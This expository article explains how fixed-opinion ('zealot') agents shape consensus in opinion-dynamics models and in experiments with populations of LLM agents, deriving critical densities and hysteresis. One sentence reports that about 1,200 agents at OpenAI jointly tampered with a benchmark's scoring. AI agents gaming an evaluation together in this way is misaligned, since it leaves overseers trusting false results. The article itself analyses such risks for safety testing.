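# Fixed-Opinion Minorities in Populations of LLM Agents: When They Capture Consensus and When Dissent Survives

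## Fixed agents, density, and the possible outcomes

A fixed agent is a group member that always states the same opinion, whatever the others say. Since the 1990s, physicists have built mathematical models of how a few fixed agents affect the rest of a group. The effect depends heavily on how the other members respond to one another. Under different rules, a small fixed minority can convert the whole group, shift the balance of opinion slightly, or disrupt agreement without winning anyone over. Since 2025, researchers have also been testing this directly in groups of AI programs that exchange messages and settle on joint answers.

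### Agents and system prompts

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. Its input, the prompt, usually includes a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's general behaviour. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, gives a one-line example: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, argues that the system prompt chiefly defines an agent, since the underlying model is in principle interchangeable.

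Researchers disagree about what else an agent needs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, reserve the word for systems that repeatedly plan, act and observe the outcome. Weber includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. Experiments on opinions in LLM populations can use agents that meet only Weber's definition. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current opinions, and asks which opinion it supports. The agent has no tools and no memory, not even of its own last answer. Such an experiment measures how a model reacts to a list of opinions, but not whether agents that keep notes and argue at length would react the same way.

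Suppose an insurer gives the same claim to five LLM agents and asks them to agree on "pay" or "refuse". Four have system prompts instructing them to study the file, read what the others wrote, and vote again each round. The fifth has a system prompt instructing it to vote "refuse" every time. After ten rounds, the four may all vote to refuse, all vote to pay while the fifth still votes to refuse, or remain split.

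The fifth agent is a fixed agent, and the other four are regular agents, which can change their opinion in response to others. The literature also uses names such as zealots, committed agents, stubborn agents and inflexibles for fixed agents, and floaters and susceptibles for regular agents. Capture occurs when the regular agents adopt the fixed agents' opinion and hold it. Dissent survives when a lasting share of the regular agents holds some other opinion.

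### A ball in a landscape

Most of the theory uses mean-field models, which track only the average share of the group holding each opinion. They assume a very large group in which anyone can meet anyone. For example, Colaiori and Castellano (2016), in *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation*, write their equations for an infinite network in which every agent is linked to every other. Chance then averages out, and the shares at one moment determine those at the next.

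The share of the group that holds A is like the position of a ball on hilly ground, along a line from 0 to 100%. The ball rolls downhill and comes to rest on a valley floor, which represents a stable steady state, meaning a set of shares that stays the same and to which the group returns after a small disturbance. The top of a ridge is an unstable steady state, because a ball balanced exactly there stays put, but the slightest push sends it down one side or the other. If there is only one valley, the group ends in the same place wherever it starts. The system is bistable if there are two valleys with a ridge between them, and the starting point then decides which valley the group ends in.

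Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, worked out a case simple enough to follow with a pocket calculator. Each round sorts the whole population at random into groups of three. Within each group the regular agents adopt the majority opinion and the fixed agents keep theirs. Let *s* be the share of the population that holds A, fixed agents included, and let *p* be the share that is fixed, all of it on A's side. A group with two or three A-holders comes out entirely A. A group with one A-holder goes over to B, except that the lone A-holder stays if it is a fixed agent. Adding these up gives

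$$s_{\text{next}} = s^3 + 3s^2(1-s) + p(1-s)^2$$

Setting $s_{\text{next}} = s$ yields the steady states. One of them is $s = 1$, everybody on A. The other two are

$$s = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + p \pm \sqrt{1 - 6p + p^2}\right)$$

With no fixed agents, the valleys are at 0 and 100% and the ridge is at 50%, so the initial majority always wins; a side that starts with 45% falls to zero in eight rounds. At *p* = 10%, the lower valley rises to 11.5% and the ridge falls to 43.5%. At *p* = 3 − 2√2, about 17.2%, the expression under the root reaches zero, and the lower valley and the ridge merge near 29%. For any larger *p*, only the valley at 100% remains.

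That value of *p* is the critical density, at which the long-run outcome changes in kind. It does not measure how quickly the population reaches that outcome. Galam and Jacobs follow a population in which 20% of agents are fixed on A and no one else supports A at the start. A needs fifteen rounds to gain a majority and only six more to win everyone. The first stage is slow because support for A changes little each round near the level where the lower stable state used to be.

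The picture also shows why a temporary minority can have a permanent effect. If the fixed agents are removed after the ball has rolled to 100%, the second valley comes back, but the ball stays at 100%. Physicists use the term hysteresis when a system stays in its new state after the pressure that moved it has gone. De Marzo and colleagues produced it in a population of 50 regular LLM agents by adding 35 stubborn ones and later withdrawing them. With a different pair of opinions, they added 225 stubborn agents, and the population returned to its old view after these had left, as a ball would in a landscape with only one valley.

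Many response rules give the population only one stable state at every density. Adding more fixed agents then moves that state further, and there may be no critical density.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

To test whether a fixed minority can overturn an existing consensus, an experiment can start every regular agent on B and every fixed agent on A. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) do this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They fill the regular agents' memories with successful past interactions in one convention, then add agents that always produce the other. Reported thresholds for LLM populations range from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

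Fixed agents who are too few to overturn an established consensus can still eliminate dissent in a divided population. Under the three-person rule with 10% fixed agents on A, an established consensus on B holds, and A's share settles at 11.5%. But if the population starts with 55% on B and 45% on A, A is already past the tipping point of 43.5%, and B dies out despite its initial majority. Colaiori and Castellano calculate the density of fixed agents above which no dissent survives, whatever the starting shares. Below that density, some of their rules still require dissenters to start with a minimum share, which they call the critical mass. Passaro and colleagues use the same term for the number of *fixed* agents needed to overturn a convention, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

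A fixed minority that fails to take over may still keep some regular agents on its side. In the three-person model, the fixed agents make their opinion impossible to eliminate but hold very few regular agents. The valley at 11.5% includes the 10% who are fixed, so only 1.5% of the population, or about one regular agent in sixty, agrees with them at any given time.

Fixed agents can still disrupt consensus even when they barely change the average opinion. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports experiments in which 10% of the LLM agents were stubborn. The population's average opinion moved by at most 0.15, but the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100% to 0% with a Llama model and from 91.4% to 70.4% with Qwen-7B. However, if the consensus rate counts the fixed agents themselves, it falls automatically whenever the other agents settle on a different opinion.

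Finally, there may be fixed agents on both sides. Galam and Jacobs find that when the two camps are equal and each is below 25% of the population, the tipping point is 50% and the initial majority wins, though never completely. When each camp exceeds 25%, the two stable outcomes merge into one at fifty-fifty, and no starting majority lasts. Small differences between the camps have large effects. With 15% fixed on B and 17% on A, A's tipping point drops to 47%. A lead of about 5.5 percentage points removes the stable outcome in which B holds the majority, so A gains the majority from any start.

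In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) study agents that copy a randomly chosen neighbour. When each side has the same number of fixed agents, the population fluctuates around an even split, and the size of its swings depends on the number of fixed agents rather than their density. A few dozen fixed agents limit the swings about as much in a population of a million as in a population of a thousand.

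### Counting the fixed agents

Where density is the right measure, papers still count it in two ways. One is the share of the whole population, *p*. The other is the number of fixed agents per regular agent, *r*, which De Marzo and colleagues write as *z*. The two are related by

$$r = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

| Fixed agents | Regular agents | Density *p* | Ratio *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
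| 1 | 19 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 35 | 50 | 41% | 0.70 |
| 225 | 50 | 82% | 4.5 |

The difference between the ratio of stubborn agents to other agents and the stubborn agents' share of the whole population is negligible for small minorities but not for large ones. The 35 stubborn agents that tipped a population of 50 others give a ratio of 0.7 but made up 41% of the total, so a reader who took the ratio for a share would overstate the attack by more than half. The 225 that failed to tip the population permanently made up 82% of the total. Colaiori and Castellano define both quantities, giving *p* in their description of the population and *r* in most of their phase diagrams.

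The papers also measure the outcome differently. Galam and Jacobs include the fixed agents in *s*, so it can never fall below *p*. De Marzo and colleagues report the balance of opinion among regular agents only, so support for the fixed agents' view can fall to zero.

In a small team, only a few densities are possible. The insurer's five agents, for example, can have a fixed share of 0, 20% or 40%. If one fixed agent captures such a team, the critical density could be 3% or 19%, and you can't tell which from experiments with five agents. Chance also matters more, because a few unlucky votes can tip a small group into an outcome when they wouldn't tip a large one. The sharp thresholds of mean-field theory therefore become gradual. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) shows this in a model of conformity and noise, where a change that is abrupt in a very large population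 becomes a smooth rise with 11 agents. Experimenters therefore define the threshold by a probability. Passaro and colleagues use the smallest fixed share at which the population flips in at least half of 200 runs.

### From zealots to system prompts

Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, trace the idea of fixed-opinion agents to work by Serge Galam and Serge Moscovici in 1991 on what Galam called biased individuals. The word "zealot" is usually credited to a 2003 paper by Mobilia, *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* Mobilia's zealot can lose its opinion to its neighbours on a grid, as ordinary voters can, but it keeps returning to its favourite at a constant rate. On a line or a flat grid, a single zealot eventually converts every voter, though extremely slowly on the flat grid. In three dimensions, its influence fades with distance. By 2007,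 papers by Mobilia, Petersen and Redner and by Galam and Jacobs used "zealot" or "inflexible" for someone who never changes opinion, and that is still the usual meaning. The older meaning may yet prove useful for LLM agents, since other agents could well talk one out of its assigned opinion now and then.

The theory is easier to apply and test with LLM agents than with people. Galam and Jacobs note that applying it to a real situation requires an estimate of how many people are inflexible, which polls might in principle provide. Nobody can set that number in a human group, but whoever writes the system prompts or adds the agents to an LLM population can at least try to, and agents are easy to copy. Researchers can also measure how the regular agents respond. De Marzo and colleagues questioned nine models on a hundred pairs of opinions and fitted a curve to the answers.

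Populations of this kind now also exist outside laboratories. Passaro and colleagues mention that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and jointly tampered with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations to test how agents behave together even when each has passed its safety evaluation alone. For example, a program that always votes "refuse" may be no cause for alarm on its own, but it can become one when four other agents start to take its vote into account.

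Not every multi-agent system fits the theory, however. Weber notes that in 2025 most deployed systems had a central agent that assigned tasks to subordinates, and a subordinate that never changes its opinion has little opportunity to sway peers it never hears from. The models apply where agents see one another's opinions and may revise their own, as in debates, votes and open platforms. The main thing to settle is then how a regular agent responds to the opinions it sees. The simplest possibility is that it copies one of them.

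## When agents copy one or a few peers

Physicists call this copying rule the voter model. It runs as a loop:

1. Pick an agent at random.
2. If it is a fixed agent, do nothing.
3. If it is a regular agent, pick a second agent at random and give the first agent the second one's opinion.
4. Go back to step 1.

One round is as many passes through the loop as there are agents, so each agent gets about one turn per round. A regular agent in this model doesn't count opinions or weigh arguments, and it gives no weight to its own previous opinion.

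Some LLM agents come fairly close to copying a peer when they talk in pairs. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), an agent discusses a statement with one opponent and may then move its own opinion one step towards the opponent's. Agents running on a Llama model usually moved, whatever the two positions were, but those running on a Mistral model seldom moved towards an opponent who disagreed with the statement.

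### Fixed agents on one side

Suppose a share *p* of the population is fixed on A, and let *b* be the share that holds B. All the B-holders are regular agents. On any given turn, a B-holder copies an A-holder with probability $b(1-b)$, and *b* falls. A regular A-holder copies a B-holder with probability $(1-b-p)\,b$, and *b* rises. The net change per round is

$$\frac{db}{dt} = b(1-b-p) - b(1-b) = -pb$$

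Two regular agents who disagree are equally likely to convert each other, so those terms cancel. Meetings with fixed agents can only reduce dissent, so it shrinks exponentially, as $b(t) = b(0)\,e^{-pt}$, over a time of order 1/*p*. With 1% fixed agents, dissent halves every 69 rounds, and with 10%, every seven. In a population of 1,000 with ten fixed agents and everyone else starting on B, the average number of dissenters drops below one after about 690 rounds.

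In the landscape picture, a voter model without fixed agents is flat, so a large population stays at its starting split. Any fixed agents on A tilt the landscape towards 100% A. There is no second valley where the population could settle, and so no critical density above zero. *The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits* (2025) reports the same outcome in a related model of language change, where zealots of a single type bring about consensus from any starting point.

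In a finite population, the voter model eventually drifts to consensus by chance, even without fixed agents. Mobilia and colleagues recall that an opinion's probability of winning then equals its starting share, so a lone A-holder among 100 agents would convert the other 99 in one run out of a hundred. If that agent is fixed, A wins every time, as Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking co-existence*. With one fixed agent in a population of *N*, the time 1/*p* is *N* rounds, which is about as long as chance alone takes to produce a consensus. The fixed agent therefore determines which opinion wins but does little to speed up consensus.

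### A single zealot on a grid

So far any agent could copy any other. In Mobilia's 2003 paper, voters copy only their neighbours on a grid, and a single zealot wins everyone over on a line or a flat grid but not in three dimensions. Intuitively, this is because a voter's opinion can be traced back in time from neighbour to neighbour, and the trail is a random walk. On a line or a flat grid, a random walk eventually visits every site, so every trail reaches the zealot. In three dimensions, the walk may never reach it.

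The speed of convergence also differs. On a line, the gap between a voter's average opinion and full agreement with the zealot shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so halving the gap takes four times as long. On a flat grid, the gap shrinks as $1/\ln t$, so halving it means squaring the elapsed time. A gap reached after ten thousand rounds would halve only after about a hundred million. In both cases, the rate at which the zealot returns to its favourite opinion hardly matters. In three dimensions, Mobilia calculates for one typical return rate that if the population starts evenly split, a voter about three steps from the zealot ends up agreeing with it only 51.7% of the time.

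These results are for an infinite grid, and the ranking is quite different in a finite one. Mobilia estimates that the time for the zealot's influence to fill a population of *N* voters grows as *N*² on a line, as *N* ln *N* on a flat grid, and only as *N* in three dimensions. For 1,000 voters, that is roughly a million rounds, several thousand, and a thousand. In a finite three-dimensional grid, the trail can't wander off forever, and it covers new ground faster than on a line. For LLM populations of realistic size, I would therefore be wary of treating the infinite-grid result as a guarantee that distant agents are safe.

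### Fixed agents on both sides

Now let a share $p_A$ be fixed on A and a share $p_B$ on B, and let *s* be the share of the population that holds A. Meetings between regular agents still cancel out, which leaves

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = p_A(1-s) - p_B\,s$$

The only steady state is $s = p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, and the regular agents split in the same proportion as the fixed agents. With 2% of the population fixed on A and 1% on B, two thirds of the regular agents hold A on average. With 20% and 10% the split is the same, but the population reaches it ten times faster. The trail argument explains the split too, because every trail now ends at a fixed agent, and in a well-mixed population it is equally likely to end at any of them. *Zealots in multi-state noisy voter models* (Khalil and Galla, 2020) extends the rule to more than two opinions. In its model, each opinion's average share among the regular agents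 equals its share of the fixed agents, as long as nobody changes opinion spontaneously.

If agents do change spontaneously, one-sided fixed agents no longer eliminate dissent. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) adds such changes at a constant rate. Switching to B spontaneously has the same effect as copying a fixed B-holder, so random switching acts like a few extra fixed agents on each side. Suppose 5% of agents are fixed on A, and a regular agent has a 1% chance per round of switching spontaneously to the opinion it doesn't hold. Random switching then acts like another 1% fixed on each side, which makes 6% for A and 1% for B, and on average one regular agent in seven holds B. LLM agents whose answers vary between samples could easily behave like this.

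The population's split fluctuates around its average. Each round, random copying shifts the split by an amount with variance proportional to 1/*N*, while the fixed agents pull it back toward the average at a rate of *Z*/*N*, where *Z* is their total number. When these two effects balance, the population size *N* cancels, and for equal camps the standard deviation of the split is about $1/(2\sqrt{Z})$. With 100 fixed agents, fifty on each side, each opinion's share stays between 45% and 55% about two thirds of the time. Mobilia and colleagues find the same dependence on *Z* on a ring and on a flat grid.

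With one fixed agent on each side, every split is equally likely in the long run. If their influence is weaker still, the population spends most of its time close to unanimity, switching between the two opinions. Chinellato, de Aguiar and colleagues found this regime in an exact solution of the same model in *Dynamical Response of Networks under External Perturbations* (2007). The fixed agents' positions can also weaken their influence. When Mobilia and colleagues placed two opposing zealots next to each other on a two-dimensional grid, the zealots' effects largely cancelled out, and the other voters were usually near consensus.

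The density of fixed agents still determines how fast the population shifts. With a hundred fixed agents in a million, a density of 0.01%, a population that starts unanimous takes on the order of ten thousand rounds to settle around the even split. An experiment that stops after fifty rounds would show almost no effect.

### Waiting for several peers to agree

In the *q*-voter model, a regular agent samples *q* others and switches only if all of them hold the opposite opinion. With *q* = 1, this is the ordinary voter model. In *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots*, Mobilia (2015) worked out how fixed agents affect the population when *q* is larger.

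Let *x* be the regular agents on A as a share of the whole population, with a share *p* fixed on A and nobody fixed on B. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-p-x)(x+p)^q - x(1-p-x)^q$$

The first term counts B-holders who happen to sample *q* A-holders, and the second counts regular A-holders who sample *q* B-holders. For *q* = 2, a factor of $(1-p-x)$ comes out of both terms. Setting it to zero gives full consensus on A, and any other steady state has to satisfy

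$$2x^2 + (3p-1)x + p^2 = 0$$

This has real solutions only while $1-6p+p^2 \geq 0$, which means up to $p = 3-2\sqrt{2}$, or about 17.2%.

The three-person majority rule of Galam and Jacobs has the same threshold. In a group of three, a regular agent changes its opinion exactly when the other two both hold the opposite opinion, so the two models have the same equation for the average change per round.

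The critical density rises with *q*. The table lists it for fixed agents that are all on one side and for fixed agents split into two equal camps. In the second case, no majority can last above the critical density.

| Peers that must agree (*q*) | Critical density, one side | Critical density, two equal camps combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 75% |
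| 5 | 32.6% | 80% |

Kitching and colleagues later showed that the last column follows the formula 1 − 1/*q*, including for values of *q* that aren't whole numbers.

When one fixed camp is larger than the other, its advantage is much greater than in the voter model. One of Mobilia's examples has 200 agents, with 43 fixed on A and 37 on B. Simple copying would give A about 54% of the regular agents. With *q* = 2, his equation has a stable state in which A holds about 91% of them, and in his simulations the lead of six fixed agents is enough for A to end up with a large majority.

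A finite population can leave any of these valleys. Mobilia simulated *q* = 2 with 20% of agents fixed on each side. A population of 100 that began with all its regular agents on B swung completely to A after about 625 rounds, then kept swinging back and forth. With 300 agents, the first complete swing took about 200,000 rounds.

The same holds when the fixed agents are all on one side. Below the critical density, a rare run of chance events eventually carries the population past the tipping point, and the average wait grows exponentially with population size. With Mobilia's rates for *q* = 2, a team of ten with one fixed agent takes about 160 rounds on average to go from unanimous opposition to full agreement with that agent. A hundred agents with ten fixed take about 40 million. Both groups have a density of 10%, well below the threshold, but dissent lasts for a long time only in the larger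 one. Above the critical density, the wait grows only with the logarithm of population size.

### Where the threshold comes from

In a population where 90% of agents hold B and 10% hold A, an agent that copies one peer is nine times as likely to meet a B-holder as an A-holder. There are also nine times as many B-holders who could switch, so the switches in each direction balance exactly. When two peers must agree, the odds become 81 to 1, so more agents switch to B than to A and the minority shrinks. Fixed agents have to overcome this pull toward the majority, and the critical density is the density of fixed agents at which they can do so from any starting split.

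Kitching and colleagues put this in more general terms. Let *f*(*y*) be the probability that an agent adopts an opinion held by a share *y* of the population. Near full consensus on A, a few dissenters *y* win over regular agents at a rate of about $(1-p)f(y)$ and lose members at a rate of about *y*. They die out if

$$(1-p)\,f'(0) < 1$$

where $f'(0)$ is the slope of *f* at zero, or how much pull a very small group has relative to its size. Simple copying has a slope of 1, so any positive *p* is enough. The *q*-voter model with *q* of 2 or more has a slope of zero, which makes an existing consensus on A stable at any density. Whether the fixed agents can create that consensus from nothing is what the critical densities in the table answer. If a small group has 1.25 times the pull its size would suggest, more than 20% of the population must be fixed to get rid of it.

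The formula also allows *q* below 1, which gives rare opinions disproportionate influence. With *q* = 0.5, a group of 1% has as much influence as a group of 10% would under simple copying. The slope at zero is then infinite, and in a large population, adding more fixed agents keeps reducing dissent but no density of them can eliminate it.

Reinforcement can also arise through single contacts. In another model that Kitching and colleagues study, an agent meets one other agent and copies its opinion at a rate that depends on that opinion's payoff against the rest of the population. As the payoff comes to depend entirely on matching others, the critical density again approaches 17.2%. The chance of switching still rises with the square of the opinion's popularity, even though one contact is enough to trigger a switch.

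Private preferences can produce a threshold without any reinforcement. In what Kitching and colleagues call the partisan voter model, half the regular agents prefer A and half prefer B, and they copy a single peer more readily when it holds the opinion they prefer. To eliminate dissent, A needs 7.7% fixed agents if regular agents are 1.5 times as ready to move towards their preference as away from it, and 40% if they are three times as ready. This model has no ridge. The dissenting share falls smoothly to zero as the density of fixed agents approaches the critical value, and the starting point makes no difference. An undecided state between A and B can also create a threshold, because an agent must then be swayed more than once to switch opinions.

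These models have a tipping point, where a population resists up to some density and then gives way all at once, only if an opinion's pull grows faster than its share. Whether real agents respond this way has to be measured. Kitching and colleagues cite experiments on people by the psychologist Bibb Latané in which influence grew with group size to the power of 0.24 or 0.46, and a study of language change that suggested a power of 1.31. The power for LLM agents may also be above 1, because *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) finds that they tend to state the majority opinion among those they remember, and that larger models do so more strongly.

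## When agents can be undecided: the density above which dissent dies out

An agent that meets a strong counterargument may say it can't decide before it changes sides. Colaiori and Castellano include this possibility in a general model of meetings between pairs of agents. Each agent holds opinion A, holds the opposing opinion B, or is undecided (U), and a share *p* of the population is fixed on A.

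The simplest case comes from a model that Marvel, Hong and colleagues published in 2012. At each meeting, one agent speaks and another listens. A regular listener that holds the opposite opinion becomes undecided, and an undecided listener adopts the speaker's opinion. An undecided speaker has no effect. A regular agent that holds B therefore has to hear A twice, without hearing B in between, before it supports A.

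Let *x*, *y* and *u* be the shares of regular agents that hold B, hold A and are undecided, and let *r* again be the number of fixed agents per regular agent. B loses supporters in proportion to $x(y+r)$ and gains them in proportion to $xu$, so its share is steady when $u = y + r$. The number of regular A-holders is steady when their losses, $xy$, match their gains, $u(y+r)$. Since the three shares add up to one, these conditions combine into

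$$3y^2 + (3r-1)\,y + r^2 = 0$$

This has real solutions only up to $r \approx 0.155$, which is a density of $p = 1-\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 13.4%. At that density B can still hold two thirds of the regular agents, but with slightly more fixed agents it ends up with none.

When agents simply copy one peer, any density of fixed agents eventually eliminates dissent. Here agents still hear one peer at a time, but the stop in the middle creates a threshold. The chance of hearing A twice running grows roughly with the square of A's share, much as it does when two peers must agree. (The naming game, a related model of competing words, has a middle state in which an agent holds both words instead of neither.)

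### What a disagreement can lead to

The general model allows every outcome of a meeting between an A-holder and a B-holder. Each outcome has its own probability, which may differ when the A-holder is fixed.

| State of the pair afterwards | Probability, regular A-holder | Probability, fixed A-holder | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold A | α1 | β1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both hold B | α2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
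| Both undecided | α3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| One A, one undecided | α4 | β4 | 0 | −1 |
| One B, one undecided | α5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| One A, one B | α6 | β6 | 0 | 0 |

An undecided agent adopts A with probability φ2 when it meets an agent that holds A, whether or not that agent's opinion is fixed. It adopts B with probability γ2 when it meets an agent that holds B. Undecided agents do not persuade other agents.

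Averaging the last two columns over the outcomes for regular agents gives the net gain of each side from one disagreement:

$$\varphi_1 = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - \alpha_3 - \alpha_5, \qquad \gamma_1 = -\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - \alpha_3 - \alpha_4$$

Here φ1 is A's gain and γ1 is B's. Their sum is never positive, because a conversion only moves a supporter from one side to the other, while an agent that becomes undecided leaves one side without joining the other.

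Let $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_U$ be the regular agents in each state, as shares of the whole population. If each agent has one meeting per unit of time on average, then

$$\frac{dn_A}{dt} = n_B\left[\varphi_1 n_A + \beta_1 p\right] + \varphi_2 n_U\left[p + n_A\right]$$

$$\frac{dn_B}{dt} = n_B\left[\gamma_1 n_A + \gamma_2 n_U - (\beta_1+\beta_4)\,p\right]$$

In the equation for A, the first bracket combines A's net change from disagreements between regular agents with the B-holders whom fixed agents convert directly. The last part is the undecided agents who meet an A-holder and adopt its opinion. In the equation for B, the first two terms in the bracket are B's net change from disagreements and the undecided agents who adopt B. The third is the B-holders lost to fixed agents, who convert some and leave others undecided.

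In these equations, fixed agents have the same average effect as a broadcast that reaches every regular agent at a constant rate. The broadcast switches some B-holders to A, makes others undecided, and moves undecided agents to A.

### The four classes

Colaiori and Castellano sort all such rules into four classes, mainly by φ1 and γ1. The other probabilities mostly determine where the thresholds lie. The last column of the table uses the example parameters from their paper.

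| Class | Rules | How dissent disappears as *p* rises | Critical density in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite critical mass | φ1 < 0, γ1 ≤ 0 | abruptly | 33.4% |
| Vanishing critical mass | φ1 < 0, γ1 slightly positive | abruptly | 39.8% |
| Zero critical mass | φ1 < 0, γ1 more strongly positive | smoothly | 77.8% |
| Total consensus | φ1 ≥ 0 | at any density above zero | none |

In the total-consensus class, A gains from disagreements or at least doesn't lose, so no term in its equation is negative. A's share can't fall, and it stops growing only when no B-holders or undecided agents remain. Even a tiny density of fixed agents is enough to produce this consensus.

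A similar argument gives an upper limit on the critical density when φ1 is negative. A's share can't fall once *r* exceeds −φ1/β1, because direct conversions by fixed agents then outweigh A's largest possible losses elsewhere. A minority of fixed agents is therefore always enough if β1 is larger than −φ1. In the examples below, the upper limit is 89%, well above the true thresholds.

For the remaining classes, it helps to ask whether a consensus on A can resist a few dissenters. Near consensus, almost every regular agent holds A, so $n_A \approx 1-p$, and there are hardly any undecided agents for B to recruit. The equation for B reduces to

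$$\frac{dn_B}{dt} \approx n_B\left[\gamma_1(1-p) - (\beta_1+\beta_4)\,p\right]$$

Dissenters gain from regular A-holders and lose to fixed ones. They die out if the bracket is negative, which means if *r* exceeds

$$r^* = \frac{\gamma_1}{\beta_1+\beta_4}$$

Let $p^*$ be the corresponding density. If $\gamma_1$ is zero or negative, a consensus on A is stable even with very few fixed agents. But $p^*$ applies only to a population already close to consensus. A large group of dissenters can sometimes survive at densities where a small one can't, because it meets undecided agents more often.

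Colaiori and Castellano's three examples with negative φ1 differ only in γ1. All three use φ1 = −0.8, φ2 = 0.4, γ2 = 0.5 and β1 = β4 = 0.1. Under these rules, A loses 0.8 supporters per disagreement between regular agents, so the thresholds are much higher than the 13.4% of the symmetric case.

### When dissent needs a critical mass

In the example with γ1 = −0.1, both sides lose supporters when agents disagree, but A loses far more. For instance, 75% of disagreements might leave the A-holder undecided, 15% leave the B-holder undecided, 5% convert the A-holder to B, and 5% change nothing.

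B's share is steady when $u = 0.4r + 0.2y$. Putting that into the equation for A gives

$$1.04\,y^2 + (0.44\,r - 0.8)\,y + 0.12\,r^2 + 0.1\,r = 0$$

Real solutions exist as long as $0.3056\,r^2 + 1.12\,r \leq 0.64$, so the critical ratio is about 0.50 and the critical density is 33.4%. Below that density there are two solutions, a stable state in which dissent survives and an unstable one that marks the tipping point. The two merge at the critical density, in what is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

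| Density *p* | B's share at the tipping point | B's share where dissent settles |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 7.7% | almost 100% |
| 9.1% | 10.6% | 94.2% |
| 16.7% | 14.3% | 87.6% |
| 23.1% | 19.1% | 79.8% |
| 28.6% | 26.2% | 69.8% |
| 33.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Both columns give shares of the regular agents. At a density of 9.1%, B dies out if it starts with well under a tenth of them, and takes over almost all of them if it starts with well over a tenth. The exact starting share B needs depends on how many agents are undecided, because B can recruit them. At the tipping point in the table, 18% are undecided. If none are undecided at the start, B needs about 13%.

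Under these rules, once the population has reached consensus on A, a small group of dissenters will fail to spread even if all the fixed agents leave.

### When a single dissenter is enough

With γ1 = 0.05, B gains one supporter from every twenty disagreements on average. This gives $r^* = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25$, so $p^*$ = 20%. Below 20%, even one dissenter in a very large population can start a revival of B.

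However, a large group of dissenters can survive until the density of fixed agents reaches 39.8%, so 20% isn't the critical density. Between these two densities, the outcome depends on B's starting share. At 30%, B has to start with about 7% of the regular agents to survive, and it then grows to 73%. Using *r*\* alone to estimate how many fixed agents it takes to eliminate dissent would give about half the correct number.

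This class also shows limited hysteresis. Suppose someone raises the density of fixed agents to 40%, waits for consensus on A, and then gradually removes them. The consensus holds down to 20%. Just below that, a single dissenter sets off a shift that leaves about 86% of the regular agents holding B. With γ1 = −0.1, the consensus would survive even the removal of every fixed agent.

With γ1 = 0.7, B wins most disagreements. For example, the A-holder might adopt B in 70% of them and become undecided in another 10%. Then $r^* = 3.5$, and the critical density is 77.8%. The outcome doesn't depend on the starting point, provided there is at least one dissenter. When half the population is fixed on A, 69% of the regular agents still hold B. When 75% is fixed on A, 13% of the regular agents hold B, and that share falls smoothly to zero as the density approaches 77.8%. If the density later falls below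 that level, dissent returns gradually.

Whether the change is abrupt or smooth depends on what a few dissenters do to their surroundings. They turn some A-holders undecided, which gives B more agents to recruit, but they also use up the A-holders from whom B gains. If the new recruits matter more, B grows faster as it gets bigger, and a tipping point appears. With the example parameters this is the case until γ1 reaches about 0.22. (The formula for this boundary in Colaiori and Castellano's paper has a wrong sign in its middle term. As printed, it gives 1.19, although γ1 can't exceed 0.8 here.)

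They also note that when agents can hold only A or B and meet in pairs, either A wins completely at any density or dissent declines smoothly. All the abrupt changes in this model depend on agents having an undecided state.

As in the models of copying, chance eventually ends surviving dissent in any finite population, though it may take extremely long.

### A majority that every rule works against

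Colaiori and Castellano point out that B can keep a majority even when both the fixed agents and the rules for regular agents favour A. For example, suppose that when two regular agents disagree, the B-holder becomes undecided 50% of the time and the A-holder 40% of the time. An A-holder convinces an undecided agent in 50% of their meetings, and a B-holder does so in 40%. Five per cent of the population is fixed on A, and each fixed agent makes a B-holder undecided in 50% of their meetings.

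If every regular agent starts on B, the population settles with 92% of regular agents on B, 7% undecided and fewer than 1% on A. Including fixed agents, an undecided agent then meets B-holders about sixteen times as often as A-holders. A's advantage in each meeting is far too small to offset this, so undecided agents return to B about thirteen times as often as they move to A.

B's majority depends on its initial lead. Under the same rules, B disappears if it starts with a small following, or if more than 9.8% of agents are fixed, whatever its initial following. An undecided state can protect an established opinion because most agents who begin to doubt it soon meet someone who still holds it.

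### What LLM conversations would have to show

To place an LLM population in one of the classes, an experimenter would have to fill in the outcome table. They would pair regular A-holders with regular B-holders and record both opinions before and after each conversation, allowing "undecided" as an answer. The same test with fixed A-holders gives β1 and β4, and conversations with undecided agents give φ2 and γ2. Many LLM experiments assign different roles, with one agent arguing and the other replying. Colaiori and Castellano show that a mean-field model can account for this by averaging the outcomes over both role assignments.

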